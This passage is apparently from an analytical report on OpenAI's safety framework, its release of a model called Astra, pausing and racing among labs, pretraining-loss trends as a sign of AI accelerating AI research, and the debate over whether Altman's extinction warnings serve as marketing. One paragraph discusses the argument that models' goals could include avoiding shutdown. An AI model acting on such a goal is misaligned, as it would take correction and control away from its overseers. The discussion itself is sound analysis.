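OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated and released Astra under the existing thresholds. It had promised a revision only on 18 August, and it does not appear to have published that revision by early December.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed the rule to halt development. It stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. That would satisfy the rule if the controls amounted to a Critical standard, but the framework sets out detailed security requirements only for High. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to check that judgement against.

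According to a disputed report, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which was to run the tests under the 2023 framework. Disbanding it would not in itself breach the 2025 version, which gives the main duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and a board committee. It would still matter who now does the testing, and whether they have as much time and independence as the team had.

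### Pausing alone

OpenAI said it slowed down in August because it needed more secure research environments and wanted stronger evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as intended. It did not say it was trying to calm a race. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had acted on the acceleration risk it described in 2023, although any delay by a leading developer might ease the pressure on others. The slowdown was also short. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning about it, whereas the 2023 forecasters had considered a further six months of delay. As with GPT-4, OpenAI did not say when the model would otherwise have been ready.

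Anthropic had set out the case against pausing alone in February 2026, when it rewrote its own safety policy. It argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. This is a stronger argument against a long pause than a short one. Two weeks spent repairing security need not make a company lose its position, and OpenAI released its most capable model soon afterwards. The argument also depends on rivals continuing, which is less certain if a leader's pause makes it easier for them to slow down too.

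By the autumn OpenAI was making a similar argument. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for shared international standards, and *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised proposals for "pacing the frontier" through collective action and government incentives. On 30 November OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and requiring developers to show adequate safeguards at each step. The proposal did not define the first threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now described its own pause as competitively damaging and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground.

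OpenAI still saw benefits in competition. In the November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that it "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. This view is compatible with common safety rules, but it is much more favorable to competition than the GPT-4 card was.

OpenAI does not seem to have published another forecast like the one it commissioned for GPT-4. The safety overview that opens the Astra card makes seven points about the launch, none about how rivals might react.

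### A measure of AI speeding up AI

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Competitors would want this information. It appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure as a common yardstick for developers and a basis for shared safety standards.

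A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*.

Researchers also call this log-perplexity, and a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses the formula above, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a model at 0.69 would give it 50%.

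*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the newer rate and more than three years at the older one.

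The data cover 13 models and a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, so progress on other kinds of text could differ, and the steeper line rests on less than a year of releases. The loss curve also does not show what caused the change. Axios reported that OpenAI used other models in a significant role to supervise Astra's training, but also that this was the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips, so either could have contributed. Sevenfold progress in loss is also not the same as the framework's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which concerns whole generations of models. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which was a gain in reasoning, and reasoning at length does not lower the loss.

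The disclosure is about AI speeding up AI research, which is a separate concern from racing. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances could come in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged shared safety measures to be more urgent. He was weighing the loss of a commercial advantage. He might also have considered whether news of a sevenfold speed-up would make rivals hurry, which is closer to what OpenAI had asked its forecasters in 2023. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for disclosing the data despite the real disadvantage to itself. He also quoted a METR staff member who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but preferred it to counting compute because much of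 the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after the company published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), that does not contain it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Euronews (2026) noted that the new document puts less emphasis on AGI.

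The newer wording is broader in that it could apply while OpenAI is ahead. It is also weaker, because Altman describes what he expects and does not commit OpenAI to stop or to help anyone else. OpenAI has not said which text prevails if the two conflict.

The promise may already have lapsed without ever applying. At Astra's launch, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide. If he is right, no other project can now come close to AGI before OpenAI does.

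## Altman's warnings and the charge that danger sells (2023 to 2026)

Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, eighteen days before the company released GPT-4. The essay lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of releasing models. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Until then he favoured gradual release, so that people and governments could adjust while the stakes were fairly low. He also promised to treat the risks of AGI as existential, meaning that they could threaten humanity's survival.

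Altman has warned about the dangers of AI since 2015 while building it. Some critics think he plays up the danger to make OpenAI's products sound powerful. Others believe he is sincere and think that makes his conduct worse.

### Warnings and launches

If Altman's warnings were advertising, one might expect them to cluster around launches. The dates of two remarks in this table are those of the news reports, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) and *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over 'potentially scary' A.I. tools* (Mollman, 2023).

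| Date | Altman's warning | Nearby launch |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | None (OpenAI did not exist) |
| June 2015 | AI will probably end the world, but there will be "great companies" first | None (OpenAI did not exist) |
| 26 January 2023 | The worst case is "lights-out for all of us" | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 12 days later |
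| 19 February 2023 | "Potentially scary" AI tools may not be far off | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, earlier that month |
| 24 February 2023 | OpenAI will treat the risks as existential | The Bing chatbot, 17 days earlier; GPT-4, 18 days later |
| Mid-March 2023 | He is "a little bit scared" | GPT-4, days earlier |
| 16 May 2023 | He tells the US Senate that AI could go badly wrong | ChatGPT's iPhone app, two days later |
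| 30 May 2023 | He signs a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | The iPhone app, 12 days earlier |
| July 2025 | He compares AI's makers to the scientists of the Manhattan Project while describing GPT-5 | ChatGPT agent, the same month; GPT-5, about two weeks later |

Most of the later warnings fall close to a launch, but so would most randomly chosen dates. OpenAI and Microsoft were launching products about every 60 days in early 2023, and at that rate a random day is 15 days from the nearest launch on average. To find a real pattern, someone would have to collect all of Altman's public remarks and check whether he talks about danger more often near launches than at other times.

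Journalists also seek out chief executives when there is a new product to discuss. *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (Hendrix, 2023) transcribes part of the March interview, in which Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News brought up the word "terrifying" herself. Altman answered that people should be happy that OpenAI was a little scared, and that they should not trust him if he claimed otherwise. He was using fear as a reason to trust the company, which is a kind of promotion, though not quite the kind his critics usually describe.

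By August 2026 Altman was complaining that AI developers had spent years discussing extinction and lost jobs but had explained the benefits badly. He made the remarks on David Senra's podcast, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026), and said he wanted the industry to promise people "more power and personal freedom". Many listeners took the remarks as a criticism of Anthropic, but he named no company. According to unconfirmed reports, he accused Anthropic directly of marketing through fear.

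Altman was arguing for a cheerful message days before OpenAI released Astra, which doesn't fit well with the idea that he uses danger to sell. The company was less cheerful that month and had just warned about the same model's hacking ability.

### How danger might sell

Critics often call such warnings "criti-hype". According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot work as advertised, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype around its target and adds to it. The definition fits outside critics best. A campaigner who attacks a product as all-powerful repeats the manufacturer's claim without being paid to, whereas a company that warns about its own product profits if people believe the claim.

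Brian Merchant made the commercial argument against OpenAI in *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 31 March 2023). He thought frightening talk helped sell the product by making ordinary people curious to try it and companies afraid of being left behind. For the second effect he drew on the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s often bought automation because they expected competitors to buy it, whether or not it was useful. Noble's history supports only part of Merchant's argument, because those managers feared their competitors rather than the machines. A claim that AI will cut labour costs would produce the same fear without any mention of extinction.

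In October 2026 Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, extended the argument to investors. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) wrote that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. OpenAI and Anthropic were both then considering stock market listings.

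Richard Seymour adds a philosophical objection in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Researchers say a model has "goals" because this helps them predict what it will do. Seymour thinks the extinction story treats those goals as real causes, which could produce further goals such as avoiding shutdown. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Even if he is right, this doesn't settle how dangerous the models are, since OpenAI had to respond to the Hugging Face breach whether or not its models had goals.

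Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Merchant listed among these harms biased results, misinformation and the use of artists' work without permission. *Discipline and Punish*, an essay on the news site Truthdig (2026), argues that apocalyptic talk misdirects opposition and regulation. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar academic argument, calling extinction a "wishful worry", an imagined threat that overshadows urgent problems.

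There is some evidence that this can happen in lawmaking. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated emotion-reading AI mainly as a tool of mass manipulation, until campaigners drew attention to the harms it was actually causing. Their success also suggests that attention can be brought back to such harms. Still, the distraction argument rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that criticism of extinction talk is common in the media but that scholars have rarely developed it rigorously.

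The last charge is that warnings lead to rules that favour large companies. Altman gave this charge some support in his Senate testimony when he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, since a large company can afford licensing more easily than a start-up can. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is already making AI "less transparent and more consolidated". His claim could be true even if everyone involved were sincere.

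Proposed rules would not all help the leading companies in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A limit on the most advanced models would bind the companies that build them first, but it could also protect their lead if it held back their competitors. Other companies profit from having no rules at all. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders are promoting the story that safety warnings serve OpenAI and Anthropic.

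### Meaning it and building anyway

The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, answered Altman's February essay on 1 March 2023. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the essay to an ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while the company keeps selling oil.

Alexander's main objection was that even harmless products can "burn timeline", or use up the time left before AI becomes dangerous. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. He thought they had probably overreacted, but if they were right, researchers had eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control it. Two weeks later, OpenAI used the term acceleration risk for a set of concerns that included these "shorter timelines".

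Alexander also tried to reconstruct why a sincere company might hurry. Suppose a careful developer is two years ahead of its careless rivals. It can slow down now and use that lead to study weak models, or slow down later and use it to study dangerous ones. Safety research on dangerous models is worth more, so the developer should keep moving fast until it reaches them. Alexander doubted that such leads last, and thought OpenAI had simply moved everyone forward together. Within months of OpenAI's early language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator.

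Alexander also considered the marketing explanation put forward by the writer Brian Chau, who had suggested that OpenAI called itself dangerous because this sounds modest while establishing that its work is exciting. Alexander said he was "not sure" this was too cynical, though he noted that OpenAI had worried about safety since its founding.

Later that month Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and hundreds of AI researchers signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, the same length as the extra delay OpenAI's forecasters had considered. Altman's essay had said that independent review before training "may be important" at some point, and the signatories replied that the point had come. Altman accepted the need for more caution but not for a pause. In April he told an audience at MIT that the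 letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time.

The dispute resumed in 2026. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states the objection in its title. By then Alexander was opposing a campaign urging worried employees to resign and speak out, partly because he wanted careful companies to keep their lead and use it for safety work. He had doubted similar reasoning in 2023. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan amounts in practice to the one favoured by people who openly want to dominate AI.

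Altman's decision to keep building can't show which group of critics is right about him. He would keep building if he were using warnings he didn't believe to sell his products, but also if he believed them and expected someone worse to build the technology first.

### Alexander's case against a plot

On 15 October 2026 Alexander dropped his earlier uncertainty. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he called the same three charges (hype, distraction and rules that favour incumbents) "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

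As evidence from outside experts, he cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who began warning the public in 2023. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence about Altman, because an executive can use a fear that other people hold honestly.

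Alexander's examples of people who left are stronger. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. These are costly signals of the kind the CSET paper described, because both people risked or gave up far more than someone does by telling a television interviewer that they are a little scared.

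The point about timing is strongest for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worried about an arms race between developers. Altman's record is shorter and more mixed. He too warned of extinction before OpenAI existed, but only months before, while he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports his June 2015 remark, which mentioned the end of the world and "great companies" in the same sentence. He also said that if he were Barack Obama, he might commit $100 billion to safety research.

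The early dates make it unlikely that Altman made up the worry to sell ChatGPT, but they don't show why he kept repeating it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) has the same gap when it defends Musk by noting that he gave $10 million to AI safety two years before critics accused him of using fear to raise sales. As Seymour notes, fear of AI was also part of the original case for founding OpenAI, so the belief and the business developed together.

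Whether the plots would be dumb depends partly on the date. By September 2026, nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026), and senators from both parties were pressing for a vote on regulation. A company that wanted customers and few rules would be unlikely to choose that outcome. In early 2023, strict rules were a more distant prospect, and frightening talk brought OpenAI attention with little downside. Even if the strategy was bad, OpenAI could still have pursued it, since companies make mistakes.

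Several of the newer critics have dropped the claim of bad faith. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and his former colleagues believe what they say. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees that they are sincere but sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. Neither concession covers Altman. Even Merchant told Hendrix in 2023 that he couldn't tell whether OpenAI's approach was fully conscious, though he thought the company must by then have noticed the publicity it was getting.

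### Evidence of an effect

Most of Alexander's argument does not refute Serazio's claim, because the claim is about the effect of warnings, not the motive for them. Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not". Testing this would require finding out whether warnings bring in customers or money.

There is little evidence that warnings of danger attract customers or investors. Merchant told Hendrix that ChatGPT's "scary ethos" explained part of its early growth, but ChatGPT had become a sensation within days of a quiet launch, before any of Altman's 2023 warnings. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that OpenAI and Anthropic warn of danger while raising capital at historic levels. But investors could also see fast-improving products and rapid growth, and might have paid as much without the warnings.

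Serazio's own research suggests that danger does not sell AI to customers. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI helping people to organise book clubs or write fan letters. If danger sold subscriptions, companies would probably use it in their advertisements. The warnings could still impress investors.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could give business buyers or investors the same description of a model, randomly add a warning about catastrophic risk to half the copies, and compare what people would pay. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Altman's complaint on the Senra podcast suggests that he now thinks fear hurts the industry, but he has an obvious interest in a more favourable message.

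A developer that warns its new model is frighteningly capable also shows competitors how far ahead it is. OpenAI's forecasters had expected quieter publicity to reduce acceleration, so even a sincere warning could make a race worse if it drew more attention to the launch. There is no direct evidence that Altman's warnings had this effect, and ChatGPT had already alarmed Google before his 2023 warnings.
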